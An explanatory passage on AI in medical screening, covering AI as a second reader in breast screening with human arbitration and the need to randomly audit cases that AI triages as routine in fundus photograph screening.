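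Another approach is to use AI as one of two independent readers and have another person arbitrate their disagreements. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which replacing the second radiologist with AI halved the number of independent human readings and found about as many cancers, but increased arbitration by 38%. The extra arbitration falls on the cases where an error is most likely. In the study's own data, second readers who saw a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a colleague), partly because AI raised more false alarms.

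*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that arbitration can correct an AI's error only if the human readers do not make the same one. Selective review has a larger blind spot, because nobody looks at the cases that the software classifies as routine. In the example above, these contain four errors per 1,000 cases, and a change in the patients or the software could raise that number without anyone noticing. The organisation therefore needs to audit a random sample of these routine cases. By the usual rule of thumb, it would need about 600 audited cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, and it would have to restart the count after each major update.
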